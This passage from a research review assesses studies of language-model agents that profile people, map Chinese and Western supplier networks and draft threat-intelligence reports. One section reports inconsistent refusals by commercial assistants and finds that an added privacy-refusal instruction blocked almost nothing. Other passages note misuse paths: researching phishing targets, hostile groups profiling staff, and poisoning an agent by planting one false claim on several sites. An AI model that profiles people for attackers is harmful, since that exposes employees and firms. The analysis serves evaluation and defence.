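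The most direct comparison comes from the email survey by Kim and colleagues, in which 33 of the 60 participants were academic researchers and 27 worked elsewhere. The models looked up all of them using the work email addresses they had supplied. At most 12.1 per cent of the academics said that a given type of email contained no accurate information about them. Among the non-academics, the figure reached 40.7 per cent, or 11 of 27 people, even when the model had searched the web. The researchers recruited the non-academics through industry contacts, so that group isn't a cross-section of the workforce either.

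Chen and colleagues report more success with people from varied occupations. They ran their agent, using GPT-4.1, on 30 volunteers of different ages and backgrounds, who checked the results themselves. The agent found an average of 67.8 facts per person, about a third fewer than for the conference authors, and the volunteers confirmed 92.3 per cent of them. But only 70.4 per cent of the web addresses it gave as sources were right. This would matter more to a stranger, who would have to rely on the sources, than to the volunteers, who could confirm facts from memory.

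That result makes it hard to argue that only academics are exposed. But Lin and colleagues say that half of the study's main participants were scholars, and they don't make clear whether that is also true of the volunteers. Volunteers may also be easier to research than other people. The researchers had trouble recruiting because people worried about what would happen to their data, and those who refuse for that reason have probably put less about themselves online.

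The volunteers' profiles are also less informative about employers than 67.8 facts might suggest. For the conference authors, the largest categories of facts were personal accomplishments and online presence. Career history and professional relationships were also well represented, and these help explain how an organization is run if the information is current. None of these studies measured how well an agent can research a company's staff. That would require taking a random sample of consenting employees from the payroll, including those with no public presence, and giving the agent credit for reporting that it found nothing.

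### Refusals by commercial assistants

Commercial assistants sometimes refuse to profile individuals, but their refusals in these studies follow no consistent pattern. In Kim and colleagues' study, Gemini 1.5 Flash refused to collect the professors' details, with or without web access, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied. In the phishing study, most models refused an explicit request for a phishing email, but none refused to research the recipient. Lin and colleagues report that in February 2026 Claude and ChatGPT's Deep Research often declined to profile people, but they give no counts.

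The fullest figures come from Chen and colleagues, who asked a range of products about the same 30 conference authors. Without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Doubao 1.5 Pro each refused 70 per cent of the time, and Qwen3 Coder 97 per cent. With search switched on, none of the assistants refused. Refusals were therefore most common where they protected people least, because almost none of the facts the models gave without search were correct. Google's deep research product was the exception and refused every request. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ran inside the researchers' own agent, it refused about one request in 30, so the product's refusals are weak evidence of what the underlying model can do.

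The researchers also tried adding an instruction to refuse work that invades people's privacy. They tested four models at four stages of the process. The instruction blocked nothing in 15 of the 16 combinations and 6.9 per cent of requests in the other. The models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

Questions about a company's staff are especially hard for a model to refuse correctly, because many people have ordinary reasons to ask them. A supplier, a recruiter or a journalist might want to know who runs a purchasing department, and so might the state-linked hacking groups that have used commercial models to profile employees. Heiding and colleagues describe the same problem with emails, where a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. A model strict enough to refuse to write phishing emails would often refuse to write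 legitimate ones too.

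## A supplier network of Chinese firms built from search results

A profile of Marrowby's staff would leave out much of what the bakery depends on, such as its flour mill and its box maker. Finding those firms is level 3 work on the four-level scale. It is hard because few companies publish full lists of their suppliers. In China, listed companies typically disclose only their largest trading partners, such as their top five suppliers and top five customers, and unlisted companies don't disclose any. Researchers often get the disclosed names from the CSMAR database.

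Fukada and Mizuno (2026), in *Snippet-Driven Supply Chain Discovery with LLMs*, searched the open web for the missing links. They started with 130,685 Chinese firms and used a language model to extract trading relationships from the short summaries in search engine results.

### Earlier networks from Wikipedia and company filings

Before large language models, researchers who wanted to extract supplier relationships from news articles often had to train a model on hand-labelled examples. In *Enhancing Supply Chain Visibility with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, AlMahri, Xu and Brintrup (2024) of the University of Cambridge avoided this training by giving GPT-4 a set of definitions and 1,277 sentences from Wikipedia pages about electric vehicles. They then turned its output into a knowledge graph. In a case study, they used such a graph to trace Audi's batteries to a lithium producer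 and the mines it owned, and found that the same producer supplied BMW and Tesla.

The model extracted 433 relationships, and 82 per cent of them matched the text. For supplier relationships, which matter most here, only 71 per cent matched. If errors are independent, both links in a chain of two supplier relationships are correct about half the time (0.71² ≈ 0.50).

AlMahri and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but they measure precision. They report no figure for recall because they considered it too much work to find the missed relationships by hand. They also checked the relationships only against Wikipedia, so a supplier listed on an outdated page could count as correct.

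*Supply chain mapping through retrieval-augmented generation* (Jackson, Saénz and colleagues at MIT, 2025) used more authoritative documents, including companies' annual reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and their calls with investors about results. In retrieval-augmented generation, software first selects passages that seem relevant, and the model works from those. Starting with three electronics manufacturers, Foxconn, Flex and Jabil, the team built a network of 4,644 nodes and 8,341 links.

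Jackson and colleagues conclude that the method can build "comprehensive" supply chain graphs. *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (Köse, Diem and colleagues, 2026) reports a precision of around 0.83 but a recall below 0.20 for the study, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The F1 would then be at most 0.32, despite the thousands of links.

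### The same five searches for every firm

Fukada and Mizuno built a fixed pipeline, not an agent. For every firm, their software ran the same five searches about its suppliers, customers and partners. A Qwen model read the resulting summaries and listed each partner, the type of relationship, the product involved and the summary that supported the claim. The software then graded the sources, matched up company names and added the links to a knowledge graph. The model never chose a search or opened a page, and the software never ran follow-up searches on the names it found. This distinguishes the pipeline from systems such as Helicase, which tackle supply-chain questions that no single document answers.

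The results therefore reveal little about how well an agent would plan its research. They show roughly how much a model can get from the first page of search results, which is usually what an agent reads first too. An agent could then check the doubtful links, though it might also give up early, as the agents in WideSearch often did.

Summaries leave out most of what is on a page, so the researchers first measured how much information they lose. They randomly sampled 100 listed firms, collected up to 30 results per search, and ran the same extraction on the summaries and on the full text of the pages.

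| | Search summaries | Full pages |
|---|---|---|
| Sources processed | 12,704 | 8,419 |
| Relationships before removing duplicates | 5,741 | 239,181 |
| Unique relationships | 3,488 | 69,024 |
| Text the model read (tokens) | 1.9 million | 488.6 million |
| Tokens per unique relationship | 558 | 7,079 |

A third of the pages yielded no usable text, although the search engine had a summary for each one. The remaining pages gave almost 20 times as many relationships as the summaries, but the model had to read 251 times as much text. At that rate, reading full pages for all 130,685 firms would take about 640 billion tokens, compared with 2.5 billion for summaries. The first ten results per search gave 93 per cent of the relationships found in all the summaries, so the main run used only those ten, which reduced the number of tokens further.

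Fukada and Mizuno treat the larger number of relationships found in full pages as better recall, but this is true only if the extra relationships are real, which is uncertain. The full pages produced an average of 697 relationships per firm, whereas Köse and colleagues cite studies of tax records in which firms average between 30 and 50 links. Hundreds per firm are possible, because listed firms are much larger than average and the pipeline also counted partnerships and membership of the same corporate group. But a long web page may mention dozens of unrelated companies, and the software split each page into chunks that the model read separately, which makes it easier to link an unrelated company to the firm. Nobody checked a sample, so it is unknown whether most of the 69,024 relationships are real.

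### Nine times as many links as the disclosure database

The main run covered 4,509 listed firms and 126,176 unlisted ones with revenue above $130 million. It produced a network of 722,115 links between 522,920 firms, about 110 times as many links as CSMAR. The researchers caution that this isn't a fair comparison, because CSMAR covers only the disclosures of listed firms.

With only the results for listed firms, the network had 61,086 links between 50,600 firms. CSMAR has 6,534 links between 7,051 firms, so the search results gave 9.3 times as many relationships and 7.2 times as many firms. Much of this advantage comes from the disclosure rules. A listed firm typically discloses no more than ten partners and sometimes withholds their names, but a search can find partners the firm hasn't disclosed.

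Fukada and Mizuno sorted websites into five tiers to show how much of the network depends on weak sources. Tier 1 is companies' own sites, tier 2 is governments and stock exchanges, tier 3 is trusted financial news, tier 4 is other media, and tier 5 is everything else, including forums and sites that copy material from elsewhere. They then removed the lower tiers one at a time.

| Sources kept | Links for listed firms | Multiple of CSMAR's 6,534 |
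|---|---|---|
| All five tiers | 61,086 | 9.3 |
| Tiers 1 to 4 | 28,347 | 4.3 |
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 27,790 | 4.3 |
| Tiers 1 and 2 | 9,481 | 1.5 |
| Tier 1 only | 327 | 0.05 |

Keeping only the three most credible tiers removes 55 per cent of the links, but the remaining 27,790 are still about 4.3 times CSMAR's total. Almost all the removed links come from tier 5, which alone supports more than half of the original network.

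The tiny number in tier 1 is odd because suppliers like to advertise their customers. The software identified a company's site by comparing its web address with the company's name, and a name in Chinese characters may not match an address in Latin letters. Some company sites probably ended up in tier 5, in which case the filter discards good evidence as well as bad.

### Coverage is not precision

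Fukada and Mizuno measured coverage, meaning how many firms and links the network contains. They did not measure precision, and they warn that the tiers don't estimate it. A tier describes the publisher, but the model can misread a reliable page. For example, a stock exchange notice might name Marrowby's mill and a pasta maker as rival bidders for a warehouse. If the model takes them for supplier and customer, the false link gets a tier 2 label.

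The network could be useful even if its precision is low. Even if every link in CSMAR is correct, the filtered network contains more correct links than CSMAR as long as its precision is above 6,534/27,790, or about 24 per cent. That could be good enough for mapping an industry. Anyone interested in a particular supplier would have to check the source of the link, which the graph records.

Other studies give a rough idea of what the precision might be. *Coverage-Aware Web Crawling for Domain-Specific Supplier Discovery via a Web-Knowledge-Web Pipeline* (Qi, Qi and Wagh, 2026) reports a precision of 66 per cent for relationships extracted from web pages about makers of semiconductor equipment. Köse and colleagues reached 88 per cent with archived pages from semiconductor firms' own sites. At those rates, between about 18,000 and 25,000 of the 27,790 links would be right. But the language, sources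 and model were all different, and a summary of a sentence or two gives a model less context than a page.

Fukada and Mizuno compare the size of their network with that of CSMAR's, but they don't report how many of CSMAR's 6,534 links also appear in their own. Those links come from the companies' own reports, so the share that the searches found would have been a test of recall, at least for large trading partners.

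Köse and colleagues compared their network with S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database, for the firms that appeared in both. Their method found 1,692 supply links among these firms, while the database had 3,031. Only 380 links were in both, about 13 per cent of those in the database and 22 per cent of those from the web. Some of the database links missing from their network may be old, since the database goes back to 1996 and the web pages only to 2015.

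An announcement from INET Oxford, an economics institute at the University of Oxford, presents the other 78 per cent as newly identified links. A link that the database lacks could also be a mistake, but a measured precision lets us estimate the maximum number of mistakes. If 12 per cent of the 1,692 links are wrong, that is about 200 errors. Even if all of them are among the 1,312 links that the database lacks, about 1,100 of those links are real. The same calculation is impossible for the Chinese network without a figure for precision.

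That figure of 88 per cent comes from only 100 web pages, which several people labelled by hand. The model found 70 per cent of the relationships stated on those pages (its recall), but most real relationships aren't stated on any of the pages. The researchers also kept pages without relationships from dominating the sample. If they used the model's own output to do this, they would have undersampled the pages where it had missed something, and the true recall would be lower.

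### One firm under several names

Coverage figures also depend on entity resolution, the step that matches different names to the same firm. Fukada and Mizuno removed endings such as "Inc.", looked up aliases in Wikidata and a company database, and merged names with similar spellings. They still call this step a bottleneck, because abbreviations, translations and subsidiaries can split one firm into several nodes or create duplicate relationships. If Marrowby's box maker appears under its legal name, an English translation and a brand name, the bakery seems to have three box suppliers. Such splits inflate the numbers of firms and links, so the ratios of 7.2 and 9.3 are probably too high, though nobody knows by how much. Some nodes weren't firms, and the researchers had to remove generic terms before ranking the best-connected companies in tier 1.

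*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how much cleaning the data affects the results. The researchers used a similar automated pipeline to map the AI industry from more than 13,000 documents. They counted about 9,700 organizations after merging duplicates, but only about 4,500 after dropping those with fewer than three mentions. Dropping rare names removes many misspellings, but it also removes small suppliers that the press seldom mentions and that other databases often lack.

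Split names also distort attempts to estimate what is missing. Qi and colleagues borrow a method from ecology, where biologists estimate how many species they have yet to see from the number they have seen only once or twice. One version of the estimate is

undiscovered suppliers ≈ f₁² / (2 × f₂)

where f₁ is the number of suppliers found on exactly one page and f₂ the number found on exactly two. Suppose a search turns up eight suppliers for Marrowby, four of them on one page, one on two pages and three on more. The estimate is 4²/2, or eight undiscovered suppliers, for a total of 16. Now suppose two of the names that appeared only once were misspellings of the suppliers that appeared most often. That leaves six suppliers, with f₁ = 2, and the estimate falls to two undiscovered suppliers and a total of eight. Two typing errors have doubled the apparent size of the supply chain.

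### Famous firms and confidential deals

Huawei has the most links in the full search-based network, with 1,610, while the power company State Grid has the most in CSMAR, with 29. Huawei also ranks first, with 260 links, when Fukada and Mizuno keep only tier 1 sources. Because Huawei isn't listed, it makes no disclosures of its own to CSMAR, and they reasonably take its prominence in the search-based network as a sign that web searches can reveal important firms that are underrepresented in the database.

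The rest of the ranking depends heavily on which sources are included. With all five tiers, it includes heavily publicized companies such as the carmaker BYD and the internet company Tencent. With tier 1 alone, the state oil company CNPC and China Railway move up to second and third. The researchers attribute this to a bias towards firms that people write about. Customers, suppliers and fans all publish news about a phone maker, while a valve maker may have just as many trading partners but almost no coverage.

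Most firms in the network have few links and a handful have very many, as in other studies of trade between firms. Over most of the range, the share of firms with more than k links is roughly proportional to k^(−2.17), so doubling k cuts the share by a factor of about 4.5. Fukada and Mizuno cite this pattern as evidence that the network is realistic, but it is weak evidence that the individual links are real. Publicity is also very uneven, so a few famous companies would probably still have had most of the links if the model had simply recorded which companies the press mentions together.

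Better searching can't reveal a confidential relationship that no public page mentions. The ecological estimate can't count such suppliers either, because it extrapolates from those that do appear somewhere. Köse told INET Oxford that any industry is "in principle, mappable" if its firms have a public web presence and disclose their business relationships online, but the second condition excludes many relationships. Fukada and Mizuno say that firms may disclose relationships for marketing or compliance reasons and keep sensitive ones private, and that a missing link should never count as evidence that two firms don't trade.

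### The researchers' warning about misuse

Fukada and Mizuno describe their network as broad but shallow. They warn that a deeper version could be used for abusive competitive intelligence, economic coercion or sanctions evasion, and they call for access controls and responsible disclosure.

The present network is far from ready for operational use. It doesn't show how much two firms trade or whether one could easily replace the other, and many of its links may be out of date. In the tax records that Köse and colleagues cite, around 55 per cent of supply links turn over from one year to the next. Anyone who wanted to put pressure on a company through its suppliers would have to check each link before relying on it, but could use the graph to decide where to start. Fukada and Mizuno suggest using summaries to decide which firms to read about in full.

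Restricting access to the finished graph would do little to stop someone from rebuilding it, since the summaries came from an ordinary search engine. Köse and colleagues paid only about $130 to have a model read the roughly 200,000 pages behind their own network.

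## Supply-chain questions that no single document answers

Fukada and Mizuno's software extracted trading partners from search summaries by running the same five searches for every firm. That can work when one page names a supplier, but it can't answer "Which Tesla components use lithium from Australian mines?", because no single page contains the answer. Answering that question requires finding out which mines sell to which refiners, which refiners sell to which battery makers, and which products the batteries go into.

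*HELICASE* (2026) describes a system that Long, Zhao and colleagues built at the University of Cambridge for questions of this kind. One team member also worked on the earlier Wikipedia network of electric vehicle suppliers.

### Searching where the graph is least certain

Helicase divides the work among several agents, all running on versions of one Qwen model. A planner splits the question into tasks. Search agents then look for evidence on each task in web pages, PDF reports and spreadsheets, running up to ten searches in parallel. A language model compares the results and gives them an uncertainty score, which is close to 0 if they all agree and close to 1 if they contradict each other.

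Reasoning agents combine the evidence and decide what should change in the knowledge graph. A coding agent then adds, merges or revises nodes and links. It also compares new names with those already in the graph, so that "Marrowby" and "Marrowby Ltd" don't become two firms.

The graph then goes back to the planner, with an uncertainty score for every node and link. The planner proposes new tasks and ranks them by how much uncertainty each is likely to remove relative to the resources it would use. The loop ends when the average uncertainty has changed by less than 5 per cent in each of three consecutive rounds, or after 10 rounds (20 for the hardest questions).

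When a new search supports a fact that is already in the graph, Helicase updates the fact's uncertainty by multiplication:

new uncertainty = old uncertainty × uncertainty of the new search

Suppose a search identifies Marrowby's flour mill with an uncertainty of 0.3, and two more searches with the same score support it. The uncertainty falls to 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, which gives Helicase's answer a confidence of about 97 per cent. That is reasonable if the searches found independent evidence. If they found three copies of the same press release, the uncertainty should have stayed at 0.3. Long and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that somebody could exploit it by planting a false claim on several sites.

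Another weakness of the formula is that a fact's uncertainty can never rise, because no search scores above 1. If Helicase has already assigned low uncertainty to a fact about the mill and a later search finds contradictory reports, the uncertainty stays low.

The scores also cover only what is already in the graph. A supplier that no search has found has no uncertainty score, so the average uncertainty can be low even when important firms are missing.

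### The lithium graph

For the Tesla question, Helicase ran five rounds and produced a graph of 28 nodes and 45 links. The average uncertainty fell from 1.00 to 0.20. Helicase treated 25 nodes as confirmed: two raw materials, five Australian mining companies, five refiners, three battery makers, four Tesla factories, Tesla itself and five products, including the Model 3 and the Powerwall. It marked the other three as highly uncertain. The links between mines and refiners were also less certain than those between factories and products, which are better documented publicly.

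Long and colleagues don't give this graph a separate accuracy score, but company announcements allow a spot check. In June 2022, Liontown Resources (2022) announced a contract to supply Tesla with up to 150,000 tonnes of lithium concentrate a year from its mine in Western Australia. *Ford delays Liontown deal* (Bawden, 2025) reports that the agreement was still running in October 2025. Liontown is not among the five confirmed miners, even though a direct contract between an Australian mine and Tesla is about the best evidence one could hope for on this question.

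Core Lithium is among the five, although its *Offtake update* (2022) reports that the deadline for a deal with Tesla passed without a completed agreement. Including the company may still be correct, because its lithium could have reached Tesla indirectly. The Northern Territory Government's *Finniss Lithium Mine opens* mentions contracts with Ganfeng and Yahua, two refiners in Helicase's graph.

Long and colleagues claim only that the supply-chain graph shows how Australian lithium "can flow" to Tesla's products. Even if every link were correct, the graph wouldn't prove that it did. Suppose a mill buys wheat from two farms and sells flour to ten bakeries, including Marrowby. Links from both farms to the mill and from the mill to Marrowby would be correct, but all of Marrowby's flour may come from one farm's wheat. Only batch or shipping records could show which farms' wheat went into it,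 and companies seldom publish those records.

### Eighty questions in four groups

To test Helicase, the researchers wrote SCQA (Supply Chain Query Assessment), a benchmark of 80 questions about personal care products, food and drink, and electronics and cars. They divided the questions into four groups of 20, according to whether the answer requires one fact or several and whether the facts are easy to find.

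| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact, easy to find | Does Pantene Pro-V shampoo contain sodium lauryl sulfate? |
| Several facts, easy to find | Which Johnson & Johnson baby products come from US factories and contain aloe vera? |
| One fact, hard to find | Who is the main supplier of potatoes for McDonald's french fries in the US? |
| Several facts, hard to find | Which Procter & Gamble hair products contain both panthenol and biotin, and which suppliers do those ingredients share? |

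Hard-to-find facts are still public, but they may appear only in the trade press, a sanctions filing or a specialist database. Annotators compiled the answers from such sources and experts reviewed them, so SCQA contains no questions about secret contracts. The two easy examples are about what a product contains and where it comes from, while the two hard ones are about who supplies whom. A question about who supplies whom is level 3 on the four-level scale when its answer links several firms.

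For the hardest group, the researchers compared each system's graph with a reference graph and calculated F1 separately for nodes and links. A link counted as correct only if both ends and the type of relationship were right. Helicase scored 0.87 for nodes and 0.83 for links. The final score, graph F1, gives nodes slightly more weight:

graph F1 = 0.6 × 0.87 + 0.4 × 0.83 ≈ 0.85

The researchers also tested models without search, along with two simpler search agents. One, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and searching for up to eight steps. The other, Tree-of-Thoughts, follows three lines of reasoning in parallel and merges the answers.

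| System | Web search | One easy fact (correct) | Several easy facts (F1) | One hard fact (correct) | Several hard facts (graph F1) | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helicase | Yes | 95% | 0.85 | 100% | 0.85 | $0.20–0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 80% | 0.55 | 55% | 0.63 | $0.45 |
| Tree-of-Thoughts on Qwen3-235B | Yes | 55% | 0.30 | 35% | 0.39 | $0.20 |
| ReAct on Qwen3-235B | Yes | 60% | 0.39 | 45% | 0.32 | $0.15 |
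| Qwen3-235B | No | 30% | 0.44 | 5% | 0.25 | Not reported |

### Knowledge already in the model

The most surprising result is that Claude, working closed-book, scored 0.63 on the hardest group, well ahead of both search agents. It also answered 11 of the 20 questions that each require one hard-to-find fact. Much of the supposedly obscure information in SCQA must therefore have been in Claude's training data.

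A high score on SCQA doesn't prove that an agent found anything by searching, partly because the questions involve some of the most written-about companies in the world. A model that can name a supplier to McDonald's from memory may be unable to do the same for a lesser-known company such as Marrowby's. Wong and colleagues excluded questions from WideSearch if a model could answer them without searching, but SCQA has no such filter.

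The result also complicates proposals to make AI safer by withholding knowledge. The earlier concern was that a model trained without information about organizations could get it back through a search tool. But a large model trained without such filtering still has a good deal of knowledge about institutions when search is turned off. A developer who wanted a system ignorant of companies would have to filter the training data as well as restrict the search tool.

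However, Claude's closed-book answers are less useful as a basis for action because they come without sources and may be years out of date. On the hair care question, Claude correctly listed some relevant products but gave wrong or unsupported supplier names. A buyer would still have to search to check every name.

The effect of search is clearest for Qwen3-235B, which was tested both with and without it. Of the 20 questions about a single hard-to-find fact, the model answered one without search and nine with search in the ReAct agent. Its score on the hardest group rose only from 0.25 to 0.32, and its score on questions that combine several easy facts fell from 0.44 to 0.39. A basic search loop evidently helped this model far more with looking up a fact than with assembling a list or a network.

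### An uneven comparison

Long and colleagues tested Claude without a search tool. Of the four models they tested closed-book, only Qwen3-235B, which scored lowest on the hardest group, was also tested with search. Their results don't show whether Helicase would beat Claude with ordinary web search, which is the choice most users would face. The 0.22 gap between Helicase and closed-book Claude on the hardest group doesn't measure what Helicase's design contributes.

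The comparison with the search agents is also uneven. They ran on Qwen3-235B, while Helicase ran on Qwen3-Next-80B, mostly in a version made for extended reasoning. ReAct was limited to eight steps, while Helicase could run for 20 rounds on the hardest questions, with several searches in each. Helicase's lead reflects some mixture of a different design, a different model and more searching.

The scoring rules favour systems that always answer, because "I don't know" counts as wrong. The rationale is that a manager needs a usable answer. A closed-book model that answers "I don't know" therefore gets the same mark as one that invents a supplier. A language model, ChatGPT 5.5, judged the answers. The researchers checked its decisions on 20 questions and agreed with more than 90 per cent of them.

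For all six systems that the researchers compared with Helicase, including two not in the table above, the link score is 0.85 times the node score after rounding. Claude, for example, scored 0.67 for nodes and 0.57 for links. Separate measurements would rarely give such a consistent ratio. These systems answered in ordinary text, and the researchers don't explain how they turned that text into graphs for scoring. The node scores, 0.87 for Helicase and 0.67 for Claude, are probably safer to compare.

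To find out which parts of Helicase matter, the researchers removed them one at a time and reran the 20 hardest questions.

| Version of Helicase | Graph F1 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.85 |
| No planning by uncertainty | 0.73 |
| One search at a time | 0.68 |
| Lowest uncertainty kept instead of multiplying | 0.65 |
| One agent does everything | 0.45 |

In one passage, Long and colleagues write that the one-agent version did worse than all the search agents, but by their own figures it scored 0.45, higher than search agents that scored 0.32 and 0.39. Another passage states this correctly. Dividing the work among agents appears to help a lot, but the one-agent version also seems to have lost the uncertainty scores, so the 0.40 drop isn't due only to having one agent do all the work.

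Surprisingly, changing how Helicase updates uncertainty hurt performance more (0.65) than ignoring uncertainty when planning (0.73). This may be because the loop ends when uncertainty stops falling. If Helicase keeps only the lowest score so far, uncertainty soon levels off and the search may end too early. The difference could also be chance, because the test has only 20 questions and the results have no margins of error.

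### Correct answers without good sources

Helicase correctly answered all 20 questions that asked for a single hard-to-find fact. With so few questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy extends down to 83 per cent. Only 13 of the 20 answers (65 per cent) came with suitable sources, which is a bigger problem for users.

Even that figure comes from a lenient test. The judge saw the answer and the websites it cited, and decided whether sites of that kind were appropriate for checking the claim, which doesn't establish that the cited page contained the answer. For the other seven questions, the user has a correct answer but no good way to confirm it. Helicase may have drawn on the model's memory, or read a good source and cited a poor one.

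Reliable confidence scores from Helicase would make up for some of this, because the user could check only the low-scoring links instead of all of them. Long and colleagues imagine a purchasing manager who acts on the high-confidence findings and sends the rest to an analyst.

The paper describes Helicase's confidence as calibrated and reports a calibration error of 0.25. This is the absolute difference between the average confidence over all the facts in the graphs and the share of those facts that were correct. Because it compares two averages, it doesn't show whether the confident findings are the correct ones. Suppose a graph has ten links. Helicase is 90 per cent confident in five, all of which are wrong, and 10 per cent confident in the other five, all of which are right. Average confidence is 50 per cent and half the links are correct, so the calibration error is zero, but a manager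 who relied on the confident findings would act on the five wrong links.

An error of 0.25 is also large even on this lenient measure, and it probably reflects overconfidence. In both examples that the researchers describe in detail, average uncertainty ended at 0.20, which implies roughly 80 per cent confidence. If that is typical, Helicase can't be underconfident by 25 points, because 105 per cent of its findings would have to be correct. A more useful test would group the links by confidence and check whether those scored near 90 per cent are right about 90 per cent of the time.

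### From a news story to affected suppliers

Helicase has to build a supplier graph before it can answer anything, but *Automating Supply Chain Disruption Monitoring via an Agentic AI Approach* (AlMahri, Xu and Brintrup, 2026) starts with a finished graph and tests what agents can do with it. Seven agents running on GPT-4o read a news article about a strike, a war or a natural disaster and look up which of a carmaker's suppliers the event affects, as far as the fourth tier (direct suppliers are the first). They then estimate the risk to each direct supplier and recommend whether to replace it, watch it or do nothing. A person reviews the plan. An average run took 3.83 minutes and cost about 8 cents, not counting the work of obtaining the graph.

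The F1 scores look far better than Helicase's. The agents scored 0.991 for extracting the relevant details from the article, 0.980 for tracing the affected suppliers and 0.962 for assessing the risk. The paper's summary gives only this range, 0.962 to 0.991, and leaves out the 0.899 scored by the agent that recommends what to do, although that agent's choice followed fixed cut-offs in the risk score. People also graded its written explanations, and its account of how the event affected the supply network averaged only 0.32 out of 1 for accuracy.

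The high scores are for an easier task, in which an agent picks the affected countries and industries out of an article and ordinary database software then traces the suppliers in a graph. Two specialists studied the same graph to invent 30 scenarios for Tesla, Mercedes-Benz and BMW, and experts used it to work out the correct answers. A false supplier link in the graph would therefore appear in both the agents' output and the answer key, and wouldn't lower the score. Most runs were perfect or nearly so, but when the first agent misread the article, the software found no affected suppliers and the later agents had nothing to work on.

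Two of the seven agents search the web, one to find out what each supplier sells and the other to look for replacements. AlMahri and colleagues didn't score either agent, so the F1 figures don't measure how well the system researches companies online.

A case study shows why the missing test matters. The researchers gave the system one hand-picked article about Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and had it advise Mercedes-Benz. It proposed replacing a British supplier of catalysts with a Belgian company, after finding no Russian firms among the Belgian company's suppliers in the graph. But if the graph is incomplete, the Belgian company could have Russian suppliers that the system missed.

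### Siemens's suppliers, five tiers deep

Another Cambridge team, Keshavarzzadeh, Sun and colleagues (2025), has mapped the suppliers of a single company, Siemens, in more depth. *Seeing the Invisible* describes a network of 797 firms and 2,270 relationships, spread over five tiers and 48 countries. The team's AI agents collect customs records, shipping documents, company registries, financial filings and news, match up the names, and compare the results with two commercial databases, S&P Capital IQ Pro and Bloomberg.

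The map is much larger than either of Helicase's detailed examples, but there is far less evidence that it is accurate. The researchers presented it in a short set of slides, with no figures for precision, recall, or how many links the commercial databases confirmed. These databases can confirm only the links they contain, and they are likely to be least complete for small firms several tiers away from Siemens.

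Köse and colleagues, who connected more than 1,300 semiconductor firms, did measure precision and found it was 88 per cent. If the Siemens links were equally reliable and their errors independent, a five-link chain from Siemens to a fifth-tier supplier would be entirely correct only about half the time (0.88⁵ ≈ 0.53). The Siemens map probably also omits many relationships. With 2,270 links among 797 firms, the average firm has about 5.7 partners (2 × 2,270 / 797, since each link connects two firms), compared with 30 to 50 in the tax records that Köse and colleagues cite. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because the map excludes firms outside Siemens's supply chain.

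Keshavarzzadeh and colleagues point out that standard measures of a firm's importance in such a network do not account for how much it ships or whether another firm could replace it. They propose combining shipment data with financial and other information to identify the irreplaceable firms, but present no test of this method.

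## Research on hacking groups, judged against analysts' work

Hacking groups, unlike most firms in a supply chain, have a particular reason to hide from a web search. Their members work under pseudonyms, and one group may go by several names. The Russian hackers known as Water Gamayun, for example, also appear in reports as EncryptHub and Larva-208. Technology companies employ threat analysts to work out who carried out an attack and how, and to warn customers. The analysts work out what happened largely from articles that other investigators publish.

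*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) turns this job into a test for language models. The tasks come from the daily routine of analysts at Microsoft, where most of the research team works. The analysts said that working through one incident typically takes several hours. Like FutureSearch's business research tasks, the test is meant to measure work that people already do for a living.

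### Sorting, searching and drafting

The analysts first reject irrelevant articles and rank the rest by urgency. They then search for pages that add to what an article reports. Finally, they draft a report on who carried out the attack and how. The report includes technical traces, such as the fingerprints of malicious files, that customers can look for on their own computers.

For the sorting test, experts judged and ranked 488 articles. The search test started from 55 articles. It had no answer key, so a language model compared each page the tested model found with the original article to check whether the page added anything. For the drafting test, experts marked 1,310 technical traces and 1,565 uses of methods listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. They also chose 412 articles from which the models had to write short accounts of the culprit and the cause.

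The researchers tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, and versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini they had fine-tuned on security data. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the articles worth pursuing | Precision | 36% | 40% |
| | Recall | 99% | 91% |
| Rank them by urgency, from 1 to 5 | Same rank as the analysts | 57% | 55% |
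| Find pages with new information | Pages per incident | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| List technical traces | Precision | 82% | 85% |
| Identify the attackers' methods | Precision | 28% | 35% |
| | Recall | 23% | 18% |
| Describe who did it | Accuracy, from 1 to 5 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Explain how it happened | Accuracy, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

GPT-4o's sorting could save an analyst reading time despite its precision of 36 per cent. Working back from the published rates gives 99 articles worth pursuing out of 488. GPT-4o accepted 273 articles, including 98 of those 99. An analyst who read only the accepted articles would skip 215 (44 per cent) and miss one worth pursuing.

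In the search test, the fine-tuned models found fewer than 0.4 useful pages per incident. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models may need to search less because of their specialized training. But the test gives credit only for finding pages, not for what a model already knows, so the fine-tuning may instead have made the models worse at searching.

Identifying the attackers' methods was the hardest task. If the scores were calculated across all the articles together, GPT-4o found about 355 of the 1,565 methods and listed about 920 wrong ones. Articles often describe what the attackers did only indirectly, so the model has to infer the methods and match them to entries in a long catalogue.

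### Accurate but too thin

The models were much better at explaining how an attack happened than at describing who carried it out. An article about an attack usually explains how it worked, but a useful description of the attacker draws on reports of earlier attacks. When describing attackers, o3-mini scored higher for clarity (4.8) than for accuracy (3.7) or completeness (3.2).

GPT-4o graded these accounts using criteria that senior security experts helped write. The researchers report that it agreed with experts more than 95 per cent of the time, after two rounds of adjustments based on about 100 articles. That figure may be too high if they measured agreement on the same articles they used for the adjustments. The results may also contain an error. The scores of o3-mini and the fine-tuned GPT-4o for describing the culprit match to within 0.001 on all six criteria, which suggests that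 somebody copied one column into the other.

Chen and colleagues set no pass mark, so the best evidence of what analysts accept comes from their comments. In one example, a model wrote only one sentence about a group, linking it to Hamas. The analysts wanted to know how long the group had been active, whom it usually attacked, what methods it used and what it had done recently. A typical comment on a draft was "generally accurate but sparse". An analyst would have to redo much of the research to add the missing details.

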